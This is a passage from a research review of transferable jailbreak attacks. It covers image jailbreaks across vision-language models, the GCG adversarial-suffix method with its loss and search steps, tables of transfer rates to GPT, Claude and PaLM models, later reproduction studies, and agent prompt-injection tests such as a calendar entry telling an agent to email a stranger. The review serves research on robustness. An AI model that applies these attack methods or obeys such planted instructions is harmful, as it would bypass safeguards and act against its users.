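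Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, tested whether image jailbreaks transfer between models, using more than 40 open models that accept pictures and text. The models differed in their image encoders, language models and training data, and the researchers tried several ways of optimising the pictures. They looked for universal jailbreaks, single images that would work with many harmful requests, and found none that transferred broadly. Attacking eight models at once didn't help either, although this approach had greatly improved attacks on image classifiers.

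The exceptions were pairs of closely related models. When two models started from identical weights, a jailbreak image made on one sometimes worked on the other, even if developers had trained the second on additional data or for longer on the same data. The image failed to transfer if they had trained one model in a single stage and the other in two, first training only the projector and then training it together with the language model. Schaeffer and colleagues concluded that transfer depends critically on how a model feeds the encoder's output into its language model.

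*Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models* (Rando, Korevaar and colleagues, 2024) studied Chameleon, a family of open models from Meta. Chameleon converts pictures into tokens, the same kind of unit it uses for text, and processes both together without a projector. With access to the weights, the researchers made images that drew harmful information from the model for 72.5% of their requests, more than they achieved with text jailbreaks optimised for the same goal. But according to Gupta and colleagues' account of the study, the images didn't transfer between Chameleon models.

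One defence did carry over in that study. Circuit Breakers, which trains a model to disrupt its own internal processing when it starts to produce harmful content, also protected against the image attacks despite being trained only on text attacks. This is some reassurance for developers who publish weights, since they may not need a separate defence for every type of input.

Both studies failed to find jailbreak images that transfer, but this does not prove that none exist, and a better method of optimising the images might succeed. They also tested transfer only between open models, so they do not directly measure transfer to closed assistants. Still, a closed assistant usually resembles any open model less than two open models built from the same parts resemble each other, so there is little reason to expect better transfer to closed assistants.

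### Pictures as changes to a model's internal state

Gupta and colleagues proposed an explanation in 2025, using a hypothesis suggested by Rylan Schaeffer, who led the earlier failed search. They argue that text is the ordinary input to the language model inside an assistant, while a picture is closer to a direct change to the model's internal state. Their theorem on representation attacks implies that such a change should transfer between two models only if their internal representations line up.

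To test this, they used 16 open assistants from a research collection called Prismatic, which combines various image encoders and language models in the three-part design. They first checked that the models were not immune to transferred jailbreaks in general. They used GCG to optimise a text suffix on two of the assistants at a time, without any picture, and tried it on the other 14. Even a single suffix had success rates ranging from 0% to 100%. The rate tended to be higher when the target shared a language model with the surrogates, and a shared image encoder made little difference. So the same kinds of models that resisted transferred images could be quite vulnerable to transferred text.

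They then compared how the assistants represented 100 ordinary pictures at three points: just after the image encoder, just after the projector and at the end of the language model. After the projector, no two assistants had similar representations. By the end, assistants that shared a language model had similar representations again. This suggests that each projector converts pictures into its own form and the language model later brings them back towards a common one.

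In the last experiment, Gupta and colleagues skipped the encoder and projector. They started from the projector's output for a picture, optimised a change to it using only the language model, and inserted the result at the same point in other assistants. These attacks transferred, though this may partly be another case of transfer between related models, since the language models in the collection come from a limited number of families. The result still suggests that the projector is the main obstacle to transferring jailbreak images.

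Schaeffer and colleagues had also considered that jailbreak images might fail to transfer because an image has so many adjustable pixels that the attack overfits the surrogate. Two findings count against this explanation. Changes to the projector's output also leave the attacker a great deal of freedom, and they transferred. Misdescription attacks can adjust exactly as many pixels as a jailbreak image, and they transfer too.

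### Whether this also explains misdescription

Attacks that make a model misdescribe a picture have misled GPT-4o on most of the pictures in several tests, which seems at first to conflict with the explanation. The altered pictures in these attacks also pass through a projector and become sets of numbers inside the language model. If every picture acts like a change to the internal state, these attacks should fail to transfer too.

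The difference lies in which parts of the surrogate the attack depends on. Pictures are ordinary input to an image encoder, and separately trained encoders respond to them in similar ways. If the attacker has altered a dog picture so that the surrogate encodes it more like a cat, the target's encoder will probably also produce something cat-like. The target's projector then converts this into the form its language model uses for cats, as it would for a real photograph of one. The attacker doesn't need to know that form, which may be completely different from the surrogate's.

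Suppose two assistants have encoders that describe a picture with two numbers, the first for how cat-like it is and the second for how dog-like. Assistant A's projector passes the numbers on unchanged, while B's swaps them, and each language model has learned to read its own projector's output. Both recognize a picture encoded as (1, 0) as a cat. Now suppose both language models have a flaw that makes them stop refusing requests when the first number they receive is −5, whatever that number normally stands for. A picture encoded as (−5, 0) triggers the flaw in A but not in B, whose projector turns it into (0, −5). But an attacker who could insert (−5, 0) directly after the projector would trigger the flaw in both. Gupta and colleagues found the same with real models.

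Li and colleagues' results fit this account reasonably well. The rates were similar for models from the same provider, at 94% or 95% for all three OpenAI models, 78% and 81% for the two Gemini models, and 29% to 37% for the three Claude models. Models that reason at length before answering were about as easy to mislead as those that don't. Li and colleagues suggest that the reasoning takes place only in text and that each provider's models share similar vision components. If so, the reasoning starts from a description that is already wrong.

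In the Bard study, Dong and colleagues also tried an attack computed through three complete open assistants. It succeeded on only 10% of pictures, compared with 22% for the attack on three image encoders. They suggested that commercial image encoders resemble open ones more than commercial language models resemble open language models. This agrees with Gupta and colleagues' explanation, but the two attacks also differed in other ways. The attack through complete assistants tried to elicit a particular sentence, which is usually harder than causing any error. Its three surrogates also all use the same type of encoder, according to Wang, Luo and colleagues' list, so they were less varied than they appear.

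Some refusals belong with misdescription because they depend on recognising what a picture shows. In 2023 Bard refused to discuss any picture that contained a human face. Dong and colleagues used three public face detectors to compute changes to 100 pictures from each of two face collections, then gave the altered pictures to Bard. With pixel changes limited to 16/255, Bard described 4% of the pictures from one collection and 8% from the other. At 32/255, it described 7% and 38%. The attack caused a separate detector to miss a face, rather than persuading a language model to drop a rule. Missing a face is an ordinary classification error, and errors of that kind can transfer.

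This explanation does not settle why providers differ. Claude's lower rates could mean that Anthropic's encoder is less like CLIP, that Anthropic trained it to resist altered images, or that the assistant processes images in a way that removes some of the alterations. Outsiders cannot easily tell which. Gupta and colleagues tested only assistants with projectors. They suspect that jailbreak images failed to transfer between Chameleon models for a similar reason, but they did not test this, and the designs of the leading closed assistants are not public.

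If the explanation is right, a closed assistant's protection against jailbreak images depends on no open model being closely related to it. Attacks have partly transferred between models that started from the same weights, which suggests that a company could lose some of that protection by publishing a model built from the same components as its private one.

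## Suffixes made on open chatbots and tried on commercial ones

The best-known case of jailbreak text transferring from open chatbots to closed ones dates from July 2023. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) described an automatic search for a string that makes a chatbot answer requests it would otherwise refuse. The researchers, based mainly at Carnegie Mellon University and the Center for AI Safety, ran the search on open models and pasted the resulting strings into commercial ones, where they sometimes worked. According to Carnegie Mellon's *Researchers Discover New Vulnerability in Large Language Models*, they had been attacking an open chatbot from Meta when one of them, Zifan Wang, decided to try the attack on ChatGPT. His co-author Matt Fredrikson said they had not set out to attack proprietary models.

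### Why text is harder to attack than pictures

Text doesn't allow the slight changes that attacks on pictures rely on. A language model reads text as a series of *tokens*, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. An attacker can replace one token with another but can't move 1% of the way between them. An attacker also can't try every combination, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁵ different strings of ten tokens.

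An attacker who has the weights can avoid searching over discrete tokens by optimising a soft prompt, which Zou and colleagues found easy to do. But the optimised vectors almost never match real tokens, so they cannot be entered into commercial chatbots, which accept only text. Earlier attempts to search over real tokens had mostly failed against models trained to refuse harmful requests.

Text attacks on chatbots are simpler than attacks on pictures because the change doesn't need to be invisible. The attacker is usually the user, who doesn't mind if the input looks strange. The added text also comes after the original request, which stays the same.

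### How GCG searches for a suffix

Zou and colleagues called their method Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG. It appends a string of tokens to the request, the adversarial suffix, and changes only that string. The search needs a number that shows how close the model is to complying, and GCG uses the probability that the answer begins with a particular compliant opening:

L = −log P(y | x + s)

Here x is the request, s is the suffix and y is the opening, a short phrase that agrees to the request and restates it. P is the product of the probabilities of the opening's tokens, each calculated as if the model had already written the ones before it. Suppose the opening has three tokens, and the model gives the first a probability of 0.001, because it would normally refuse, and the other two 0.9 each. P is then about 0.0008 and the loss is 7.1. If a suffix raises the first probability to 0.5, the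 loss falls to 0.9.

The loss doesn't depend on the rest of the answer. Zou and colleagues found that once a model had started to agree, it usually went on to give the harmful content. A complete answer would have been a worse target, since a request has many possible answers and a model may assign a low probability to the chosen one. Targeting only the first word would also have been risky, because the suffix might have changed the subject and led the model to agree to something harmless.

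To lower the loss, GCG first uses the gradient to estimate how placing each vocabulary token at each position in the suffix would change the loss. These estimates take little compute but are unreliable, because a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change and swapping a token is a large one. GCG therefore uses them only to shortlist swaps. It then runs the model on a sample of the shortlisted swaps, measures the actual loss for each, keeps the best one, and repeats the process. For example, three swaps might have estimated loss reductions of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4. If the loss actually rises by 0.2 for the first and falls by 0.1 and 0.3 for the others, GCG keeps the third, although its estimated reduction was the smallest.

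None of these steps was new. AutoPrompt, a method from 2020, used gradients to shortlist swaps and then ran the model to test them, but it considered swaps at only one position, picked in advance, while GCG considers all positions at once. With the same number of model runs per step, GCG made Vicuna 7B, an open chatbot, produce an exact harmful sentence in 88% of cases, compared with 25% for AutoPrompt. On Meta's Llama 2 7B Chat, the rates were 57% and 3%.

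### One suffix for many requests and several models

A suffix optimised for one request on one model may depend on the details of both. To find a suffix that works more widely, Zou and colleagues added up the losses for many requests and several surrogates:

total loss = Σₘ Σⱼ −log Pₘ(yⱼ | xⱼ + s)

The sum runs over every surrogate m and every request j. The suffix s is the same in every term, while each request has its own opening yⱼ. With 25 requests and four surrogates there are 100 terms, and GCG keeps a swap only if it gives the lowest total among the candidates. Using many requests makes the suffix universal, and using several models is meant to make it transfer, for the same reason that an ensemble of image classifiers produces more transferable adversarial images.

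This sum penalises failure on a single surrogate more heavily than the 2016 formula for pictures, which could be lowest when the attack had no effect on one of the four surrogates. If three surrogates give the opening a probability of 0.99 and a fourth gives it 0.0001, the total loss is 9.24, compared with 2.77 for a suffix that gets 0.5 from all four. The search therefore favours a suffix that has some effect on every surrogate.

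The surrogate models have to divide text into the same tokens so that the attacker can add their gradients together. The target model can use different tokens, because the attacker sends it the finished suffix as ordinary text. The suffixes worked on several models that divide text differently from the surrogates.

### The AdvBench requests

To measure success, Zou and colleagues wrote a test set called AdvBench. It has a list of harmful sentences that an attacker tries to make a model repeat exactly, and a list of harmful instructions that the attacker tries to make it follow. The paper describes 500 of each. The 2025 survey *From LLMs to MLLMs to Agents* reports 574 sentences and 520 instructions for the expanded version. Many later jailbreak studies use the instructions.

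In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) compared all 520 AdvBench instructions with one another and found that over 45% were nearly identical to another one, using a similarity threshold of 0.95, where 1 is an exact match. More than 11% were almost exact copies. At a looser threshold of 0.85, only about 11% had no close match, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample of school mathematics problems. A success rate on AdvBench therefore reflects far fewer than 520 distinct cases. Some of the instructions Zou and colleagues held back for testing probably also resembled those they had used to optimise the suffixes, which would make the suffixes look more universal than they were.

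Golchin and Wetter also criticise the wording of AdvBench's requests, which is often so openly criminal that it seems designed to trigger a refusal. Models comply with few of these requests when asked directly, so AdvBench may be a poor test of how they respond to attackers who disguise their aims. *JailbreakBench* (2024), a later test set, has only 100 distinct harmful requests, 18 of them from AdvBench. It also includes 100 harmless requests on the same topics, which show whether a defence simply refuses anything that contains a suspicious word.

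Zou and colleagues counted an answer as a success if it made a reasonable attempt to carry out the instruction, which sometimes took human judgement to decide. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) found that the usual methods of scoring jailbreaks substantially overstate their success compared with human ratings, partly because an answer can comply without containing anything useful. It is unclear how much this affects the 2023 results.

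### Results on open models

Before trying any transfer, Zou and colleagues took two open models separately, optimised one suffix for each on 25 requests, and tested it on the same model with 100 new requests. The suffix worked on 98% of the new requests for Vicuna 7B and 84% for Llama 2 7B Chat. Because it worked on almost every request on Vicuna, transfer rates from that model are about the same whether or not they include requests where the suffix failed on Vicuna itself.

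"Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models" tested three suffixes on 388 new requests. Two came from separate runs, each on both the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter Vicuna models. The third came from a run on those two models and two Guanaco models, another family of open chatbots.

Success rates were close to 100% on several open models that were not used as surrogates, but much lower on ChatGLM 6B. The rate on Pythia 12B was one of the highest, but it is weak evidence of the attack's effectiveness, because telling that model to begin its answer with an agreeable phrase also worked nearly every time.

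### The transfer table

The results on commercial models varied much more. The table gives the percentage of the 388 requests that each model complied with.

| What the researchers sent | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The request alone | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| The request and an instruction to begin agreeably | 5.7 | 13.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
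| One suffix made on Vicuna (the better of two) | 34.3 | 34.5 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 31.7 |
| One suffix made on Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
| All three suffixes joined together | 79.6 | 24.2 | 38.4 | 1.3 | 14.4 |
| Any of the four strings above succeeds | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

Even the single suffixes had a large effect on four of the five models. PaLM 2, the Google model behind Bard at the time, complied with none of the plain requests and with more than a third of those that carried the Vicuna and Guanaco suffix. The same suffix worked on only seven of 388 requests to Claude 2 (1.8%). Later groups have often failed to reproduce rates as high as those reported for the other four models.

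Adding the Guanaco models seems to have raised the success rate against Claude 1 from 2.6% to 37.6% and slightly lowered it against GPT-4. But only one suffix was made with both Vicuna and Guanaco models, so chance could account for part of the change. The researchers made two Vicuna suffixes using the same procedure with different random starting points, but they report only the better rate, so the table doesn't show how much two such suffixes can differ by chance.

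Joining the suffixes gave the best result for any single string on GPT-3.5, but it did worse than the separate suffixes on GPT-4 and PaLM 2. GPT-4 often responded to the very long string by asking what the user meant.

### How much the scoring rule adds

The last row uses any-of-several scoring. Its success rates are higher than those of the single suffix made on Vicuna and Guanaco by 39 percentage points for GPT-3.5, 30 for PaLM 2, 18 for GPT-4 and 10 for Claude 1. For Claude 2, the difference is one request.

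Most of the gain on GPT-3.5 came from the joined suffix, which reached 79.6% by itself. An attacker who knew it was the best string for GPT-3.5 would gain only 7 more points by also trying the other three. But an attacker who had never queried the model wouldn't know which string to choose, and on GPT-4 the joined suffix was the worst string in the table.

Extra attempts on GPT-4 helped less than independent attempts would have. At the three rates in the table, 34.5%, 29.1% and 24.2%, independent attempts would have succeeded at least once on 65% of requests, even without the weaker Vicuna suffix. The measured figure was 46.9%. The suffixes must have tended to succeed on the same requests, so some requests were much harder to break than others whichever suffix the researchers used.

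PaLM 2's results are not directly comparable with the rest. The researchers set the GPT and Claude models to give the same answer every time they received the same input, but left PaLM 2 on its default setting, which adds randomness, because it produced harmful answers more often that way. They generated eight PaLM 2 answers to each input and counted a success if any of them complied. If every answer to every request had the same chance of complying, a 5.4% chance would be enough to produce the 36.1% reported for a single suffix. Requests differ in difficulty, so the true average chance is probably higher, but it could still be far below 36.1%. The 66.0% in the last row allows up to 32 answers to each request.

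In their slides, *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned LLMs*, Wang, Zou and colleagues compare how often the request alone succeeds with how often at least one of several suffixes does. On GPT-4, the success rate appears to rise from 8% to 47%. With a single mixed suffix, it rises to 29%.

The paper's text gives other figures for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Its introduction reports success rates of up to 84% on the two models, but the table doesn't list that number for either. A later passage gives 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4, and attributes them to suffixes made on the two Vicuna models alone. The text's figures for PaLM 2 and Claude 2 match the table's any-of-several row throughout. The table is the best source to quote because it shows which surrogates and scoring rule produced each number.

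Some of the paper's most striking examples also required manual work. One author spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request that had failed on GPT-3.5, which raised the success rate to nearly 100%. The example of Claude 2 giving harmful instructions required a preliminary exchange that the researchers wrote. These examples show that a person can build on a transferred suffix, but they don't measure how often the suffix transfers.

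### Searching for too long

Zou and colleagues tracked a suffix as they optimized it on Vicuna and Guanaco. The loss on these surrogate models dropped steeply in the first half of the run and only slightly after that. Success on the closed models rose in the first half and then fell. The researchers interpreted this as a sign of overfitting, which repeated optimization steps can also cause with adversarial images.

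Overfitting also means the table may not show the best rates the method could have reached, because the researchers chose the suffixes with the lowest loss on the surrogates. An attacker who sends nothing to the target faces the same problem, since the point where overfitting begins shows up in the target's answers but not in the surrogate loss.

### Why Vicuna may have been a good surrogate

GPT-3.5 was the easiest commercial model to attack, and Claude 2 the hardest. GPT-4 and Claude 2 resisted the attack better than their predecessors, so newer models may have been becoming more robust. Zou and colleagues thought this might be misleading, because Vicuna's developers had trained it on conversations with ChatGPT, which made it partly an imitation of GPT-3.5. Work on image classifiers had already found that attacks transfer better between a model and its imitation than between independent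 models, and Papernot and colleagues had deliberately trained their surrogates to imitate the target.

The researchers proposed testing the idea by training similar imitations of Claude and GPT-4 and checking whether attacks on those models improved. As an early result, they reported that suffixes optimised on LLaMA models trained on Claude's answers had a higher average success rate across a group of closed models than suffixes from other surrogates. Because this was an average over several targets, the gain may not have come from attacks on Claude. Later studies have tested the idea more directly.

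Imitation can't be the whole explanation, because Vicuna's suffixes also worked on PaLM 2, which had no known connection to ChatGPT. In a talk that December, *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Kolter (2023) said that he and his co-authors didn't know why the attacks transferred. He thought the most likely reason was that all the models had learned from similar internet text, and he compared the suffixes to the fragile features that Ilyas and colleagues had found in pictures. Some suffixes contained recognisable phrases, including one close to a trick that users had already discovered by hand. This is only weak evidence that the search was finding patterns in the shared training text, since many other suffixes were gibberish.

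Claude's chat website also appeared to block some requests before they reached the model. The researchers said this filter, which Anthropic did not apply to its API, might have made their attacks succeed less often. They expected attackers to get around it, because detectors built to catch adversarial images had repeatedly failed.

### Disclosure and the companies' response

Zou and colleagues sent preliminary results to OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publishing. They gave short notice, telling Anthropic, Google and OpenAI earlier in the same week, according to Metz (2023) in the *New York Times*. Anthropic's interim head of policy told him that the company was studying ways to block such attacks and had more work to do. OpenAI thanked the researchers and said it was continually making its models more robust, and Google said it would keep improving Bard's safeguards.

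The researchers released their code but only some of the suffixes. They argued that the method was simple, similar techniques were already public, and any determined team would have found it. They thought the immediate harm was small because people were already sharing handwritten jailbreaks, and they wanted to publicise the weakness before companies gave language models the power to act on their own. They also expected the published suffixes to stop working.

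The Center for AI Safety announced the attack in *AI Safety Newsletter #17*, which called safety controls "almost useless" against it. That is hard to reconcile with a success rate of 2.1% on Claude 2. The newsletter also criticised Meta for allowing anyone to download Llama 2, but the suffixes in the transfer table were made on Vicuna and Guanaco. Both were built on Meta's earlier LLaMA, whose weights had leaked. The table does support the newsletter's broader point that one company's open model can expose weaknesses in another company's closed one.

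According to the newsletter, the companies took "preliminary measures" against the attack. Kolter said in December that he thought these amounted to a filter for the exact string published in the press. Such a filter would not block a different suffix from the same search. At the start of the talk, he showed that a suffix could still make ChatGPT, running GPT-3.5, explain how to hotwire a car, and said that this worked about half the time. GPT-4 was harder to attack.

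Kolter also described two stronger responses, from OpenAI and Anthropic. About two months before the talk, the attacks had stopped working on ChatGPT, which would begin an answer and then withdraw it. Kolter suspected that OpenAI had added a second model to check the answers and later removed it because it interfered with ordinary use, though he couldn't confirm this. Anthropic seemed to have extended whatever protected Claude 2 to Claude 1, which became much more resistant than it had been in July. The researchers could still break it with some manual work, and Kolter took this to mean that a better automatic search would also succeed.

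## How far suffix transfer has been reproduced, up to the models of 2026

Zou and colleagues described their results as the first to show "reliable transfer" of automatically generated jailbreaks across many language models. They reported no transfer results for Llama 2 7B Chat, though, and that model had resisted direct attack better than Vicuna. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested the claim on 13 open models, including Llama 2, and found that suffixes transferred to some and not to others. They published an expanded version in 2025 as *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*. ("Trigger" is their word for an adversarial suffix.)

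### Suffixes on 13 open models

Meade and colleagues used the three sets of surrogates that had worked well for Zou and colleagues: Vicuna 7B alone, both sizes of Vicuna, and both sizes of Vicuna and of Guanaco. They ran GCG three times on each set, using 25 requests from a cleaned-up portion of AdvBench. They then tested the suffixes on the same 25 requests, which should have favoured the attack because the suffixes didn't have to work on new requests.

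The Llama Guard classifier marked each answer as harmful or harmless. The success score was the rate of harmful answers with the suffix minus the rate without it, with negative differences counted as zero. Without a suffix, Koala 7B gave harmful answers to 32% of the AdvBench requests, so a rate of 40% with one would score only 8 points.

Suffixes made on Vicuna alone worked to some extent on Guanaco 7B and Koala 7B, and two of the three surrogate sets produced suffixes that worked on MPT-7B-Chat. The suffixes had little effect on OpenChat 3.5, an exception among the models without special safety training. In the 2024 version of the paper, the average gain was zero for Google's Gemma 7B, Llama 2 7B Chat and Starling 7B beta. The 2025 version reports average gains "close to zero" for all six models in those three families.

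A gain of zero on 25 requests is weak evidence if it comes from one suffix, because a suffix that worked on 2% of requests would fail on all 25 about 60% of the time. The evidence is stronger when nine suffixes from three surrogate sets all gain nothing, though they were all tested on the same requests. Either way, the results rule out anything like the rates Zou and colleagues found on GPT-3.5.

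Overfitting might have caused some of these failures. Meade and colleagues ran each search for up to a day, on average more than three times as many steps as in the original study, and kept the suffix with the lowest loss on the surrogates. Zou and colleagues had seen success on closed models fall during the second half of a much shorter run. But Meade and colleagues also repeated part of the original experiment with the original number of steps and scoring method on 388 new requests. The results for Guanaco, MPT and Vicuna were similar to the published ones, and there was again no transfer to Llama 2 7B Chat. So the two studies disagree mainly because they chose different targets.

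Suffixes made with two other automatic methods, BEAST and AutoDAN, were just as inconsistent, and did especially poorly on the same six models.

Meade and colleagues then used those six models as surrogates, singly and in pairs. Suffixes made on Llama 2 7B Chat did not transfer to the 13B version, or the other way round, even though the two models come from the same developer and family. This is partly because the attack itself worked poorly. Suffixes made directly on Llama 2 13B Chat raised its rate of harmful answers by an average of only 4 points, so they had little effect to transfer. When the researchers attacked both sizes together, two of the three suffixes got nothing harmful out of either.

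Among closed models, they reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4. They drew few conclusions from this because OpenAI might have patched either model without saying so, and outsiders don't know what filters or hidden instructions surround the models. By "inconsistent" transfer they mean that a suffix made on one set of surrogates fails on most other models. They do not claim that widely transferable suffixes don't exist.

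### Preference optimisation and fine-tuning

Developers had trained all six resistant models for safety with *preference optimisation*, in which a model learns from comparisons between a better and a worse answer. The best-known forms are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimisation (DPO). Developers had trained the other seven only with *fine-tuning*, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers, which may include refusals.

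This plausibly matters because preference optimisation shows the model a harmful answer and makes that answer less likely. Fine-tuning on refusals makes a refusal more likely after a harmful request, without showing the model a harmful answer to avoid. GCG works by raising the probability of a compliant opening, so it should have to raise that probability further when training has directly lowered it. Meade and colleagues did not test this mechanism.

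They tested how much protection fine-tuning gives. One of their models was a copy of the untrained Llama 2 7B, fine-tuned on the answers of Llama 2 7B Chat. With no attack, it gave harmful answers to an average of 0.2% of requests across five test sets, compared with 1.0% for Starling 7B beta. After 100 steps of GCG's search, the suffixes had raised the rate of harmful answers by at least 40 percentage points on this model and the other fine-tuned ones, but had not raised it on Llama 2 7B Chat or Starling. The copy had learned to refuse harmful requests as Llama 2 7B Chat does, but not to resist GCG as well. Suffixes made on other models also transferred well to several of the fine-tuned ones, including Koala.

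The evidence that preference optimisation is the cause is less solid. Meade and colleagues made one controlled comparison, training the same 1.3-billion-parameter model on the same data, once by fine-tuning and once by DPO. GCG broke both versions equally fast. Meade and colleagues suggest that the model was too small, or the data too limited, for DPO to work properly, which may be right. But the other comparisons are between models that differ in many ways, and human attackers had also extensively tested several of the preference-optimised models. GPT-3.5 doesn't fit the distinction either, since OpenAI trained it with human preferences and it was still the easiest commercial model to attack.

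### The best of fifty suffixes

Huang, Shah and colleagues at Berkeley and New York University claim in *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* (2025) that some suffixes are universal and transferable even when made on one model for one request. They made a separate suffix for each of 50 AdvBench requests and tried every suffix on all 50 requests and on five open models. Llama Guard 2 judged the answers.

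Fewer than 10% of the suffixes worked widely, but those few worked very well. On Llama 2, GCG succeeded on 34% of requests when the researchers used each suffix only on the request it was made for, while the best single suffix succeeded on 88%. Switching to the best single suffix also raised the best transfer rates from 50% to 94% on Vicuna, from 54% to 92% on one version of Mistral 7B and from 22% to 82% on a later version.

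A suffix made for one request can work better on a second request than the suffix made for the second, which would be impossible if the search always found the best possible string. Huang and colleagues infer that GCG's results are far from the best possible and vary a lot by luck. When they repeated the search from ten random starting points, the suffixes differed greatly in how widely they worked. Some requests also gave consistently better suffixes than others. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) supports the weaker part of the claim, that a suffix made for one request can work on others. Of 1,200 suffixes, each made for a single request on Google's Gemma 2 2B, most worked on at least 2% of a pool of 741 requests. That is a low bar, and the result doesn't show that the suffixes work on other models.

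The two studies conflict less than their titles imply. If one suffix in ten transfers widely, a researcher who makes three has a 73% chance of finding none that do, and one who makes nine has a 39% chance. Small experiments can therefore miss the dangerous ones. That share may differ between the studies, because Meade and colleagues made each suffix for 25 requests. Both studies also found that transfer to Llama 2 was poor, and Huang and colleagues found the same for Llama 3.

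The paper defines the best of the 50 suffixes by its success on a given target, and finding it there would take 50 × 50 = 2,500 trial answers. But the paper's cost comparison implies only one query per request, so it is unclear how much the closed-model success rates depend on earlier access to the target.

For those models, Huang and colleagues introduced a method that also suppresses a signal associated with refusal inside the surrogate. They reported success rates of 90% on GPT-3.5, 86% on GPT-4o-mini, 76% on GPT-4o, 66% on o3-mini, 54% on o1-mini and 48% on o1-preview. These figures are all for the variant that starts from a prompt written by a person and produces readable text; the table lists the variants separately. Each figure is for a single string made on Llama 3 and tested on 50 new AdvBench requests.

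| Method | Kind of text | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Mostly unreadable | 20% | 0% | 2% | 2% |
| GCG with the new method | Mostly unreadable | 86% | 30% | 22% | 22% |
| AutoDAN | Readable, from a handwritten start | 72% | 14% | 56% | 60% |
| AutoDAN with the new method | Readable, from a handwritten start | 90% | 52% | 76% | 86% |

Ordinary GCG hardly transferred to the newer models, even when the researchers counted a request as broken if any of the 50 GCG suffixes worked on it. By that measure, the success rate rose to 70% on GPT-3.5 but stayed at 2% on GPT-4o and was 0% on o3-mini. However, GCG succeeded on only 2% of requests on Llama 3 itself, so there was little success to transfer. The version with the new method succeeded on 58% of requests on Llama 3 and 22% on GPT-4o.

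The 22% is the paper's best evidence that gradient-made strings can still transfer to a fairly recent closed model. It is well below the headline 76%, which an attacker using this method could reach only by starting from a human-written prompt.

An earlier approach made up for weak suffixes by trying many of them. *AmpleGCG-Plus* (2024) reports that its predecessor, AmpleGCG, a model trained to generate suffixes, succeeded on 6% of requests to a June 2023 version of GPT-4 and 16% of requests to GPT-4o, with 200 tries per request. The newer generator raised the GPT-4 rate to 12%.

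### Results on GPT-5 and its contemporaries

By 2026, researchers were testing transfer not only on chatbots but also on agents that read email, browse files and move money. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) tested whether prompt injections made on a small open model would work on agents built from leading closed models. They used AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces in which an agent comes across text planted by an attacker while doing a task for its user. In one task, the user asks who else is coming to an event, and the calendar entry contains an instruction to email a stranger.

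The attack surrounds the planted instruction with strings optimised by GCG. It succeeds only if the agent does what the attacker wants, such as sending the email. A program checks this by inspecting the simulated workplace afterwards, which avoids the errors of a model acting as judge. Meeting this standard is harder than getting a chatbot to agree, since the agent has to use the right tool with the right details.

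The surrogate was Qwen3-4B, an open model from Alibaba with 4 billion parameters. The researchers tested transfer on 20 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal. The transfer rates cover only injections that had worked at least once on Qwen3-4B. Some injections were made for one task, and others were universal, made to work across many.

The injections kept much of their effect across the Qwen family. Task-specific injections succeeded in 61.3% of runs on Qwen3-4B, and universal ones in 47.5%. The rates were 24.7% and 36.0%, respectively, on Qwen3-32B, and 24.4% and 29.6% on the largest model, which has 235 billion parameters. On a version of the largest model that reasons at length before acting, they were 21.7% and 22.3%.

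Some of this success may come from the attacker's instruction, which the injections contain in plain words, rather than from the optimised strings. On Qwen3-4B, that instruction alone worked about 25% of the time in the simulated Slack workspace and 20% in the bank, but almost never in the other two settings.

Outside the Qwen family, the attacks mostly failed. GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 all did what the attacker wanted in fewer than 2% of runs. Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 1.9% of runs with task-specific injections and 7.7% with universal ones. Hofer and colleagues suggest that Gemini may share more weaknesses with Qwen than the others do, though with only 20 combinations the difference could depend on a few of them.

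For jailbreaks, the most useful comparison is in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026), a study of how to combine defences. Before adding any defence, Luo and Han ran 19 published attacks on six models, using the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench. Attacks of the same type got the same number of tries, as did a baseline of sending the plain request repeatedly. The judge was a classifier released with HarmBench, a 2024 test set of harmful requests.

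The table puts the two studies' results for GCG together.

| Target | Tested by | Task | Judge | What counts as one attempt | GCG success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Luo and Han | Answer a harmful request | HarmBench classifier | Any of 15 tries | 99% (56% with no suffix) |
| GPT-4o | Luo and Han | Answer a harmful request | HarmBench classifier | Any of 15 tries | 15% (7% with no suffix) |
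| Claude Sonnet 4 | Luo and Han | Answer a harmful request | HarmBench classifier | Any of 15 tries | 2% (5% with no suffix) |
| GPT-5 | Hofer and colleagues | Obey an instruction planted in an agent's data | Program that checks the outcome | Each run | under 2% |
| GPT-5-mini | Hofer and colleagues | Same | Same | Each run | under 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Hofer and colleagues | Same | Same | Each run | under 2% |
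| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Hofer and colleagues | Same | Same | Each run | 1.9% task-specific, 7.7% universal |

The upper and lower rows measure different things, so the table does not rank the models. The 15% for GPT-4o favors the attacker, because a success rate of about 1% per try would produce it if every try had the same chance. The suffix succeeded on 8 more requests out of 100 than the plain request did, and some of that gain could be luck. On Claude Sonnet 4, repeating the plain request worked slightly better than adding the suffix (5% against 2%), but the difference is too small to show that the suffix made the attack less effective.

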